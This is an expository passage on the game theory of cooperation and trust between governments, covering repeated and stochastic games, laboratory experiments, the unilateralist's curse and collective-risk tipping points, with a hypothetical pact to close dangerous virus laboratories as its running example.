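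Game theorists often ask whether cooperation would still be the better choice at even odds, a test they call risk dominance. Giving B's two strategies a probability of one half each, grim trigger does at least as well as constant defection when

R + (1 − δ)S + δP ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP + P,

and therefore when

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P) / (T − S).

In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived this stricter condition from axioms and found that it predicted behaviour well in an experiment. In the running example, the condition requires a δ of 0.60 instead of 0.33, rising to 0.92 if S is −20 and 0.98 if S is −100. Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) had already argued that economists were too quick to expect cooperation in repeated games, because in many relevant cases cooperation is an equilibrium but fails this condition.

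Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet, because A then receives S for k rounds instead of one. The left side becomes δᵏ, as before. The table gives the lowest δ at which cooperation meets the condition.

| | A notices before the next round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B is sure to start by cooperating** | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **Even odds, S = 0** | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
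| **Even odds, S = −20** | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **Even odds, S = −100** | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Even a perfectly patient government would need to expect more than 50 rounds of dealings to have a δ of 0.98, and more than 500 to have a δ of 0.998. A leader who has a 10% chance of losing office each year and does not care what happens afterwards cannot have a δ above 0.9. Even odds are only a benchmark, and a government with good evidence about its partner can cooperate at a lower δ. But the table suggests that repetition helps least when a one-sided loss would be very large and cheating is hard to spot, which is also when it is most needed.

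### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested these conditions by having people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continues with a fixed, known probability, which serves as δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) is a survey that pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Most participants played a series of these games with different partners, and the survey focuses on their first choice in each game.

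By the seventh game, 49% of opening moves were cooperative when δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it wasn't. The stricter condition predicted cooperation slightly better, with 56% cooperating where it held and 16% where it did not. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but failed the stricter condition, people cooperated about as rarely as in a single encounter. In two treatments with payoffs close to the running example's, the stricter condition requires a δ of about 0.61. An estimated 76% of players always defected when δ was 0.5, compared with 11% when it was 0.75.

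Passing the stricter test did not guarantee cooperation, which became very common only when δ was well above the threshold. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) also describes this pattern.

One treatment comes closer than the rest to a large one-sided loss. On the scale of the running example, T would be 6 and S would be −14. Its δ of 0.75 was above the 0.5 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but below the 0.9 needed for the stricter condition. Very few people cooperated, as the theory predicts, though with only 20 participants this is weak evidence.

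The effect of δ grew with experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased cooperative openings by 14 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. Players also learned from their partners, and were 12 points more likely to open cooperatively if their previous partner had. Two governments that sign a pact against a catastrophe have had no practice games with the same stakes, so they may do worse than the experienced students, whose results fit the theory best.

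Cooperation also drops close to zero in the final round when the number of rounds is fixed, but games that end at random show no similar drop. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in games with a random end than in fixed games of the same expected length. A later comparison using contributions to a public good found no such difference overall.

Unlike governments, most of these players could not talk to each other. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derived a different critical discount factor for players who communicate first, and it predicted their behaviour better than the usual critical discount factors. The exact thresholds above therefore should not be applied to negotiated treaties.

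In 15 of 17 treatments in the survey, most players followed one of three strategies: constant defection, grim trigger or tit for tat. Unconditional cooperators made up at most 3% of players in all but two treatments, but an estimated 24% in one where 86% of players began by cooperating. Perhaps some people stop making their cooperation conditional once that seems safe. But conditional and unconditional cooperators behave identically until somebody defects, so some of the 24% may have been willing to retaliate and never had reason to.

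### How vigilance fades

The similarity between tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators can undermine cooperation over time. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) modelled a population in which each member always defects, always cooperates or plays tit for tat. Members tend to copy whoever is doing well, and occasionally one switches strategy at random. A few tit-for-tat players can take over a population of defectors, because they cooperate with each other and lose little to defectors. Once the defectors are gone, unconditional cooperators do as well as tit-for-tat players, so their share can grow by chance. When there are enough of them to exploit, defectors return and the cycle repeats.

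If vigilance lowers a player's payoff even slightly, selection steadily favors unconditional cooperation instead of leaving the population to drift toward it. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* points out that two tit-for-tat players can fall into a long vendetta after one mistake, while unconditional cooperators never do. However, Imhof and his colleagues found that a population can spend almost all its time playing tit for tat despite the cycle, so the drift need not make defection the norm.

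A few unconditional cooperators do not make defection worthwhile. With the running example's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, a lone defector averages 5 a round against each unconditional cooperator and 2.3 against each tit-for-tat player, while everyone else averages 4 with each other. Defecting does better than cooperating only if more than about 63% of the population cooperate unconditionally. If tit-for-tat players take five rounds to notice a defection, that threshold falls to about 44%.

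Something similar could happen inside a single government. An inspectorate that has found nothing in twenty years looks like a waste of money, whether B is honest or merely deterred. If A's finance ministry cuts the inspectorate's budget and B does not cheat the following year, the cut seems harmless. After enough such cuts, A has moved from conditional cooperation to bare trust without deciding to, and B may notice the change before A does.

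Checking less is not always a mistake, however. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) treat trust as a decision to check a partner less often, and ask when it succeeds. They were interested in people's dealings with chatbots and other software, but their model is a general repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. A game lasts 50 rounds on average, and a tit-for-tat player loses 0.25 in every round to find out what its partner did.

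The model includes two strategies besides the usual three. A trusting cooperator plays tit for tat until its partner has cooperated at least three more times than it has defected. It then keeps cooperating and checks its partner's move in only a quarter of rounds, returning to tit for tat if it finds a defection. A patient cheat cooperates until it has won its partner's trust, then defects in every round.

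The trusting cooperator was the most common strategy when checking reduced a player's payoff by between 0 and about 0.3 a round. It avoided most of that loss and still caught a cheat within about four rounds. If it checked too rarely, other strategies displaced it: tit for tat when the loss from checking was small, the patient cheat when it was intermediate, and constant defection when it was large. When the loss was small and trusting players checked too rarely, their presence reduced cooperation below the level tit for tat would have achieved without them.

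Han and colleagues then multiplied all the payoffs by a factor representing the importance of the dealings, but left the amount deducted for checking unchanged. In games of about 20 rounds, trusting cooperators did well at moderate importance but almost disappeared when the factor reached 1,000. The patient cheat was then by far the most common strategy, because it gained more from one betrayal than it could lose in the remaining rounds. In longer games, trust survived at higher stakes, since many rounds of cooperation could make up for a few of exploitation. A pact against catastrophe has very high stakes, and a betrayal may leave no chance to recover in this way.

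The model puts trust at a disadvantage by assuming that the patient cheat knows exactly when its partner will start to check less. In reality, the cheat might have to guess. Han and colleagues suggest that trusting players should keep the timing secret. For A, that would mean cutting the number of inspections if it must, but not publishing the schedule.

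## When a single defection can be final

Grim trigger deters B because both governments will still exist the year after a breach and face the same choice with the same payoffs. A catastrophe can leave only one government, or neither, able to act that next year, and then the conditions in the previous section no longer hold.

### Stochastic games and absorbing states

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 to describe interactions whose conditions change as people act. The game is always in some state, such as "both countries intact". The state determines the payoffs for each combination of moves, and the moves, together with chance, determine the next state. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state. Vrieze and Thuijsman (1989), in *On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States*, call a state absorbing if the probability of ever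 leaving it is zero, whatever the players do. An irreversible conquest puts a country in such a state, and so does an epidemic that kills most of its people.

The folk theorem says that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than the punishment payoff. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended it to stochastic games, and *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) extended it to stochastic games in which players see only imperfect signals of each other's moves. Fudenberg and Yamamoto require that, whatever one player does, the others have some chance of steering the game into any of its states, so that no single player can make the process irreversible. As *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2014) summarises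 it, Dutta's condition is that the starting state affects neither the payoffs that patient players can reach in the long run nor the worst that others can inflict on them. A game with an absorbing state in which one country lies in ruins meets neither condition.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto need the condition because of how their proof works. Their players follow a plan that depends only on the current state until the game returns to the state where it began. They wait until then to reward or punish each other for what the signals showed in the meantime. Patient players don't mind the wait, because the others can make a return likely before long. But if the game never returns to that state, the players never carry out the punishment. Fudenberg and Yamamoto also note that any single-round game can be seen as the first period of a stochastic game with an absorbing state. A relationship that one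 move can end may therefore be no better for cooperation than a single encounter, however long the parties expected it to last.

More patience may not help either. In an example by Renault and Ziliotto, each of two players has a chance to stop the game and take half a unit a round for good. If neither stops, the first player collects 1 a round and the second collects nothing, until they permanently swap payoffs. There is only 1 a round to share, so both will go along only if the split is exactly equal. They must therefore swap when exactly half the discounted total has passed, which is possible only if δᴺ = 1/2 for some whole number N. Cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is 0.5, about 0.71 or about 0.79, but not at the values in between, and such gaps continue however close δ gets to 1. Nothing like this can happen under the ordinary folk theorem, though a shared lottery drawn during play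 would undo the example.

Responding quickly may help sustain cooperation where patience doesn't. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) let the rounds become very short while the state changes at a fixed rate over time. This resembles a danger that builds over years between governments that can respond within days, but not a surprise attack that succeeds at once.

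Vrieze and Thuijsman proved that every two-player game in which all states but one are absorbing has at least an approximate equilibrium, though not necessarily a cooperative one. In one part of their proof, if a player departs from the agreed play without ending the game, the other punishes the departure afterwards. If a move might end the game, the proof instead shows that the player has nothing to gain from it. A pact against a catastrophe likewise has to ensure that no party gains from a move that might cause the catastrophe.

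### A betrayal that disables the other side

Suppose B can use a secret laboratory to strike A so hard that A can never act again. B gets 5 that year and 5 in every later year, because nobody is left to stop it. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, this is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50, while keeping the pact is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40. Betrayal is worth more at every other discount factor too, because both sums are divided by 1 − δ. In the ordinary repeated game, a government that cared about the distant future was a safer partner than one that cared only about the next election, but here it has more to gain from betrayal because it puts more value on the extra 1 it would get in each later year.

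If A can also strike, and simultaneous strikes leave both countries standing with 2 a year, the four outcomes are worth 50, 40, 20 and 0. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma multiplied by ten, so no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice, just as in a single encounter. If T is 3, as in the stag hunt, the outcomes are worth 30, 40, 20 and 0, and the trust threshold is two thirds, which is also the same as in a single encounter.

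This result depends heavily on the assumption that the strike is certain to work. If it disables A with probability s, and otherwise A survives and defects for ever, B's expected value from betrayal is

5 + 0.9 × (50s + 20(1 − s)) = 23 + 27s.

This exceeds 40 when s is above 0.63. Even an almost perfectly patient B would betray if s were above two thirds. So A needs a good chance of surviving the first blow for its threat to deter B, though it doesn't need to be invulnerable.

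The result also depends on what B gets after it wins. If B gains 5 in the year of the strike and v in each later year, betrayal is worth 5 + 9v, which exceeds 40 only if v is above about 3.9. A victor that had lost its main trading partner, or had to govern a ruined and hostile country, might well gain less than that each year. But governments considering a surprise attack may overestimate v, so A can't count on B to calculate this correctly.

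### A danger that both sides accept

Now return to the shared loss, with the 10% chance of an escape from each government's open laboratories recurring every year. An escape still costs each government C, but it also ends their dealings, leaving nothing to gain afterwards. Sorin and Vigeral (2018), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, define an absorbing game by what each pair of moves pays now, the probability that it ends the game, and what the players get after that. The same bookkeeping works here. If a government gets u in a normal year and the hazard is h, the value V of continuing in the same way is

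V = u − hC + δ(1 − h)V,

and therefore

V = (u − hC) / (1 − δ(1 − h)).

The hazard is 10% if one government defects and 19% if both do. With a δ of 0.9, the values to A are:

| | Value to A | C = 0 | C = 15 | C = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate for ever** | 4 / 0.1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **A defects alone for ever** | (5 − 0.10C) / 0.19 | 26.3 | 18.4 | −5.3 |
| **Both defect for ever** | (2 − 0.19C) / 0.271 | 7.4 | −3.1 | −34.7 |
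| **A cooperates alone for ever** | −0.10C / 0.19 | 0 | −7.9 | −31.6 |

In the C = 0 column, an escape does no harm beyond ending the relationship, yet cooperation is still worth more than defecting alone. A year of cheating gains 1 but has a 10% chance of destroying a future worth 0.9 × 40, or 36, which is an expected loss of 3.6. In the single encounter, a government would give up cheating on a cooperative partner only if C exceeded 10.

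B would therefore keep the pact even if A practised bare trust, whereas in the ordinary repeated game B's best reply to bare trust was to defect in every round. Retaliation makes defection even less attractive. If A responds to a breach by permanently reopening its laboratories, B can expect about 11 from defecting when C is 0, compared with 23 in the ordinary repeated game.

Both governments also need less trust to begin cooperating. If each must choose once between permanent restraint and permanent defection, the trust threshold at C = 15 is about 0.18, compared with 0.57 in the single encounter. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but a government would defect only if it were very suspicious of the other.

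All this requires that the hazard is not negligible and that the government cares about the future. Cheating on a partner who never retaliates is unattractive when h(36 + C) is greater than 1. If C is 0, the hazard must be above about 2.8% a year. A government with a δ of 0.5 values the future at only 4 instead of 36, so even at a hazard of 10% it would cheat unless C were above 6.

### Partners who need each other alive

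*A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2019) describes a related game in which two animals on a long journey face the same dangers each day. Each animal either always cooperates or always defects, and neither can punish the other. If one dies, the other has to finish the journey alone.

In one of their examples, a cooperator has an 80% chance of surviving a day with another cooperator and 60% with a defector. A defector has a 90% chance with a cooperator and 70% with another defector. A lone animal of either type has only a 30% chance. On a single day this is a prisoner's dilemma. Their formulas give these chances of surviving the whole journey:

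| | 1 day | 3 days | 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator with a cooperator** | 80% | 37.3% | 10.1% |
| **Defector with a cooperator** | 90% | 35.3% | 6.1% |
| **Cooperator with a defector** | 60% | 19.0% | 3.1% |
| **Defector with a defector** | 70% | 21.8% | 2.8% |

On a three-day journey the game becomes a stag hunt, and from five days onwards a cooperator does better whether its partner cooperates or defects. A defector makes itself a little safer each day by putting its partner at risk, but has to go on alone once the partner dies.

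Real partners can change their behaviour, so *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game* (Salagnac and Wakeley, 2021) lets them switch from cooperating to defecting partway through the journey. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, reasoning back from that round leads both players to defect from the start. With the survival chances above, by contrast, both animals should defect only on the last day, when they no longer need each other. Even if each expects this, both do best to cooperate on every earlier day, however long the journey is. Salagnac and Wakeley find that the best number of defections is typically small even in very long games, provided that a lone survivor's prospects are poor.

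When a lone animal's prospects are good, the results can reverse. Wakeley and Nowak give an example in which cooperation is the better choice on a single day whatever the partner does, but a lone animal has a 90% chance of surviving each day, a higher chance than any animal with a partner has. As the journey gets longer, the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, studied players who can end their association, and found that cooperation benefits when the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low.

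*High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* (2025) gives a rule for populations in which each player either always cooperates or always defects. A player who earns too little in a round may die or go bankrupt. Unconditional cooperation is stable if x/z is greater than T/R, where x is the expected duration of mutual cooperation and z is the expected duration of exploitation. With T = 5 and R = 4, mutual cooperation has to last more than 25% longer than exploitation. The virus pact with a shared loss easily meets this condition. With later years discounted, cooperation lasts 10 years and exploitation about 5.3, so cooperation lasts about 90% longer.

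In that model, harshness supports bare trust because a defector who kills its partner has nobody left to exploit. The same harshness destroys bare trust in the one-sided case above, where B goes on collecting 5 a year after A's death.

The survival game is also limited as a model of two rival governments, because its favourable results concern large populations, where a type spreads if it survives better on average. Wakeley and Nowak note that in a population of one cooperator and one defector, all that matters is which outlives the other. On the six-day journey, the defector's chance of doing so is 6.1% and the cooperator's is 3.1%. Two governments that care mainly about outlasting each other are in the same position, even if both would survive longer by cooperating.

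### The sceptic and the believer

The shared-loss case worked because both governments believed in the danger. Suppose that A believes in it and sets C at 60, while B thinks its laboratories are perfectly safe. If B expected A to respond to a breach by reopening its own laboratories for good, B would keep the pact, because by its own estimate it would get 40 from cooperating and 5 + 0.9 × 20, or 23, from cheating.

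Once B has defected for good, A can hold back, which is worth −0.10C / 0.19, or join in by reopening its laboratories, which is worth (2 − 0.19C) / 0.271. Joining in adds about 7.4 in ordinary payoffs and about 0.175C in expected losses, so A prefers to hold back when C is above about 42. In the single encounter, the threshold was about 22. It is higher here because a B that never stops will probably cause the catastrophe eventually anyway, and A's laboratories would mainly bring it forward.

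At C = 60, A gets −31.6 by holding back and −34.7 by joining in. B can work this out from what A has said about the danger. It concludes that A won't carry out its threat, so it can defect every year without A joining in and get 50 instead of 40. A's greater fear makes A easier to exploit, because at C = 30 joining in would have been the better reply (−13.7 against −15.8) and B would have had reason to take the threat seriously.

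B may defect even if it accepts that there is some danger. If it agrees that C is 60 but puts the hazard at less than about 1% a year, it will still expect to do better by defecting against a partner who holds back. B acts on its own estimate, which may be badly wrong. If A's figures are right, B has exchanged a future worth 40 for one worth −5.3.

A shorter threat is harder to dismiss. Suppose A reopens its laboratories for one year and B then returns to the pact. At C = 60 this is worth

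2 − 0.19 × 60 + 0.9 × 0.81 × 40,

or about 19.8 to A, far more than the −31.6 it gets by holding back for ever. A should try it even if it sees only a 2% chance that the year will change B's mind. However large C is, the chance never has to be above about 12%, because the alternative is to live with B's laboratories indefinitely. If B expects a one-year reply to every breach, it gets 39.2 from cheating once, slightly less than the 40 it gets from keeping the pact. So it would be wrong to say that a frightened party can make no credible threat. What it can't credibly threaten, once C is above about 42, is to join in for good.

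Even the short threat is risky to depend on. To carry it out, A must deliberately take part in something it has called a potential catastrophe, in a year when it estimates a 19% chance of an escape. B may doubt that any government would do that, and so may A's own scientists. If the alarm was false, A will have created a danger where there was none. The threat also works only by a small margin, since B would accept the year of punishment and cheat again if it valued the gain from cheating at 2 instead of 1.

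A should therefore respond to a breach without joining the dangerous activity. To deter the complete sceptic, the response only has to leave B worse off by a little more than 1.1 a year, starting the year after the breach and lasting as long as the breach does. Trade restrictions might do that, as might a reserve that lets A recover its position without reopening the laboratories. Neither depends on B believing in the danger, and A can carry them out whatever it believes about C, as long as they don't hurt A too much.

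### Learning from the first breach

Conditional cooperation depends on learning from the first bad experience, which does little harm in the ordinary repeated game. Against a partner who defects every year, a grim-trigger player gets 0 in the first year and 2 in every later year, while a player who practises bare trust gets 0 every year. At a δ of 0.9, being ready to learn is therefore worth 18.

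If the first breach disables A with probability f, this falls to 18(1 − f), which is 9 at f = 0.5 and 0 at f = 1. A government that plans to retaliate after a breach it cannot survive is in the same position as one with no plan, although it may have spent much more on retaliation. It needs a plan that works before or during the breach.

A clean record is also little help in identifying a partner who would betray only once. If B is waiting for a decisive advantage, it will behave exactly as an honest government would until it has one, like the patient cheat in Han and colleagues' model.

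When the loss would be shared, the parties most need to learn how great the danger is, and learning this from experience is slow and harmful. Suppose an observer gives equal odds to A's view, that one government's open laboratories carry a 10% risk of a catastrophic escape each year, and B's view, that they carry none. After ten years without an escape, the observer should still put the probability that A is right at 26%. It takes 21 years without an escape to bring this below 10%. If A is right, there is an 89% chance that the catastrophe will happen within those 21 years, which would prove the danger to B but leave no pact for B to rejoin.

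Evidence that can be gathered without the catastrophe is much more useful. The governments could release a harmless microbe inside a laboratory and see whether it turned up outside, or compare records of small leaks that hurt nobody. A bad result might persuade B that the hazard was above 1%, the level at which it stops wanting to cheat, even if B never accepted A's estimate of 10%. The governments would have to run the tests before B restarted its work, and B would have to agree to them while still believing they were unnecessary.

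## How the risk changes with many parties

Every calculation so far has involved two governments. If ten governments run virus laboratories and all promise to close them, the pact depends on ten sets of leaders, and an escape in any one country could start the epidemic.

### Small chances that add up

Suppose each of n parties has a probability p of defecting in any year. The chance that nobody defects in t years is (1 − p)ⁿᵗ, so the chance of at least one defection is

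1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ.

If each of ten governments has a 1% chance (p) of defecting in any year, the chance that at least one defects within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, even though each would defect only once a century on average.

Most defections might do no great harm. If each of ten parties has a 1% chance of defecting in any year, and 5% of defections cause a catastrophe, then each party has a 0.05% chance of causing one in any year. The chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is then 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%.

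| Parties | Years | At least one defection | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 2 | 50 | 63% | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | 63% | 5% |
| 10 | 50 | 99% | 22% |
| 50 | 50 | almost 100% | 71% |

Only the product of n and t matters, so ten parties face as much risk in ten years as two parties face in 50. To keep the chance of catastrophe below 1% for 50 years, each of the ten could defect only about once in 2,500 years. Each could still defect once a century if only one defection in 500, rather than one in 20, led to catastrophe.

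The formula assumes that one party's defection makes another's neither more nor less likely. But a war or a cheap new technique might tempt all ten governments at once. In the extreme case, either all ten defect in a given year or none do. The chance of any defection in 50 years then falls from 99% to about 40%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 22% to 18%, because ten laboratories are open in any year with a defection. Such a pact could easily go decades without a breach and still be almost as dangerous as one that somebody breaks every ten years.

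Correlation between defections is much more dangerous if one defection provokes others. Suppose that whenever one government reopens its laboratories, the other nine do the same for the rest of the year, and then all ten return to the pact. With p still at 1%, the chance of catastrophe within 50 years rises to 86%. The threat of retaliation should make governments less likely to defect, but p would have to fall to about an eighth of its original value to bring the risk back to 22%. The case for responding to a breach without joining the dangerous activity is therefore stronger with ten parties than with two.

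### The most optimistic party decides

A government may defect because it honestly misjudges the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which each member decides alone whether to take a step that affects everyone. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who thinks it is beneficial. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported one or two dozen rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

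In the running example, a government gains by defecting alone only if C, its loss from an escape, is below 10. Suppose C is 15 and each government estimates it independently, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5. Each government then has a 16% chance of estimating C at below 10 and wrongly concluding that it would gain by defecting. The chance that at least one government makes this mistake is 29% with two governments, 50% with four, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

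None of these governments is biased, and their average estimate is very accurate. With ten governments, the chance that the average falls below 10 is less than 0.1%. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns how a group's collective judgement improves as the group grows. In a larger group the average is more reliable but the most extreme estimate is less reliable, and without a binding agreement the most extreme estimate determines what happens. The curse doesn't depend on selfishness either, since every member in their model wants only the common good.

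The 82% figure assumes that the errors are independent, but governments read many of the same studies. If half the variance in their errors came from shared sources, the chance that at least one of the ten would put C below 10 would be about 54%. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would be 16% for any number of governments, but their average would be no more reliable than a single estimate.

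The parties could reduce this risk by sharing their evidence, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that this can be impractical, particularly when the information is itself dangerous, such as the recipe for a virus strain. They also describe a correction that a party can make without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize the most. Similarly, a party that thinks a step is safe can ask what it should believe if everyone else disagrees. In one version of their model, where a step is as likely to be good as bad, two parties should each act only if they estimate its value at 0.54 standard errors or more. With four parties, the threshold rises to 1.

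This correction could help even a selfish government, because it would suffer from a shared loss too. If nine governments think the laboratories are dangerous and a tenth does not, the tenth has good reason to check its figures. But it has to accept that the others are about as competent as it is, and it may not if it is convinced that its containment is better than anyone else's.

The curse also applies to false alarms. Bostrom and colleagues include cases where any member can spoil a joint undertaking, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. If any one of ten governments can end the virus pact by declaring a breach, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking an ambiguous water sample for proof of cheating, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will end the pact by mistake.

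*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, history does not support the case for conformity. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, since a lone dissenter is sometimes right. It is weaker when a mistake would be irreversible, because there may be no chance to learn from it. Australia survived Austin's release of rabbits, and later settlers could learn from his mistake.

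### When a tipping point enforces the agreement

In the virus example, each open laboratory adds some risk. Other dangers have a tipping point, a level at which the catastrophe begins. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) asks whether fear of a tipping point could hold a climate treaty together without outside enforcement. He suggests his model could also apply to debris in orbit, antibiotic resistance and the collapse of fish stocks.

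In a game devised by Milinski and colleagues (2008), six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, a player can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the rest of their money. If it falls short, each player has a 90% chance of losing everything they have left. If all six give €20, each keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each can expect €4. If five players will give €20 each whatever happens and the sixth gives nothing, the fund stops at €100 and the sixth can also expect only €4. The sixth does better by giving €20, so everyone giving €20 is an equilibrium. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, since no single player can raise €120, which makes the game a six-player stag hunt.

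Barrett's model applies this to countries that cut their emissions. One of his examples has 20 countries, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2. If the total cut is less than 600 units, every country loses X.

To reach 600, each country has to cut 30 units, which costs it 450. A country that ignored the tipping point would cut only 1 unit, at a cost of 0.5. If it did this while the other 19 kept to the treaty, it would save 449.5 but lose 29 in ordinary benefits and X in the catastrophe, so it does better by keeping to the treaty if X is above 420.5. The countries as a group would want to avoid the catastrophe if X were above 50. They face a prisoner's dilemma if X is between 50 and 420.5, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is higher. In the coordination game, "Nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe," Barrett writes.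 A treaty is still useful because it lets each country know what to expect of the others.

This changes if nobody knows where the tipping point is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 700 units. To be completely safe, each of the 20 countries has to cut 35 units. A country that cuts one unit less saves about 34, after subtracting its own lost benefit, and raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 200. It will cut the full 35 only if X/200 is at least 34, so X must be about 6,800 or more. But the group as a whole would want complete safety if X were above 150. For any X between these two figures, all the countries would like to be completely safe, but each does better by cutting a little less than its share.

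Barrett concludes that uncertainty about where the tipping point lies will usually turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about how much damage crossing it would do does not have this effect if countries care only about the expected loss. His example of a danger with known timing but uncertain consequences is the Millennium Bug. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) extended the analysis to other ways in which risk can fall as contributions rise. They found that the shape of this relationship can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible.

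The virus pact is closer to the uncertain case. A government that opens a laboratory raises the chance of an escape by at most ten percentage points. If a single open laboratory were certain to start an epidemic, the deterrent would be ten times as strong. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine could solve the climate problem by setting off a catastrophe once emissions reached a stated level.

### Experiments with a shared disaster

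Milinski and colleagues had ten groups of students play the six-player game with a 90% risk of loss, and only five groups reached €120. Barrett thinks the other five almost certainly failed mainly because the players could not communicate. Milinski's team also tried lower risks. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version, most groups in the original experiment failed. Failure is less surprising at the lower risks. At 50%, a player in a group where nobody gives anything can expect €20, the same as in a group that succeeds. At 10%, the player can expect €36, so it is better to give nothing.

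People gave more when the risk was high, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that most groups missed the target by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail, because the players contributed most of what was needed to prevent the loss and were still exposed to it.

Communication seems to help, as Barrett expected. Tavoni and colleagues (2011) found that groups did much better when players could make non-binding pledges. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped cooperative players keep cooperating when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

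In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that a known tipping point made success almost certain, even when players did not know how large the loss would be. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they asked how much uncertainty it takes for cooperation to collapse. They divided 500 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the tipping point required, each member lost €15.

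Cheap chips alone could not make a group safe, so groups also needed expensive ones. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95. If the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, holding back also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. The player should therefore contribute the chip if 15/w is at least 0.95, that is, if w is at most about 15.8. In theory, groups can cooperate when the range is 10 chips wide but not when it is 20.

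Before buying anything, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. The pledges were not binding. Each version of the game had ten groups.

| Tipping point, in chips | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
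| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, no group escaped, although the average tipping point was the same and the range only ten chips wider.

The results for pledges are the most relevant to trust with no plan for defection. The players came from the same student population and made the same kind of promise, but the share who kept it fell from 98% to 18% as the incentive to do so weakened. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had faced little uncertainty said they used pledges mostly to show what they meant to do, while those who had faced more said they used them mostly to encourage others to contribute. A partner's record of keeping its promises is therefore weak evidence that it will keep them once its incentives change.

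Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose only once. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, returned to a ten-round game in which players could see each other's contributions. Their 240 participants played in groups of six, and each person started with $40. The average chance of avoiding the loss was 90% when the target was exactly $120, and 42% when it could be anything from $0 to $240. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, the corresponding fall was from about 85% to almost zero. Seeing others contribute over several rounds may therefore help people keep cooperating when the target is uncertain, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

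Groups also contributed more than self-interest would predict, about $101 per group rather than about $11 when the range of possible targets was widest. Average contributions still fell short of pledges, by a wider margin when the target was more uncertain.

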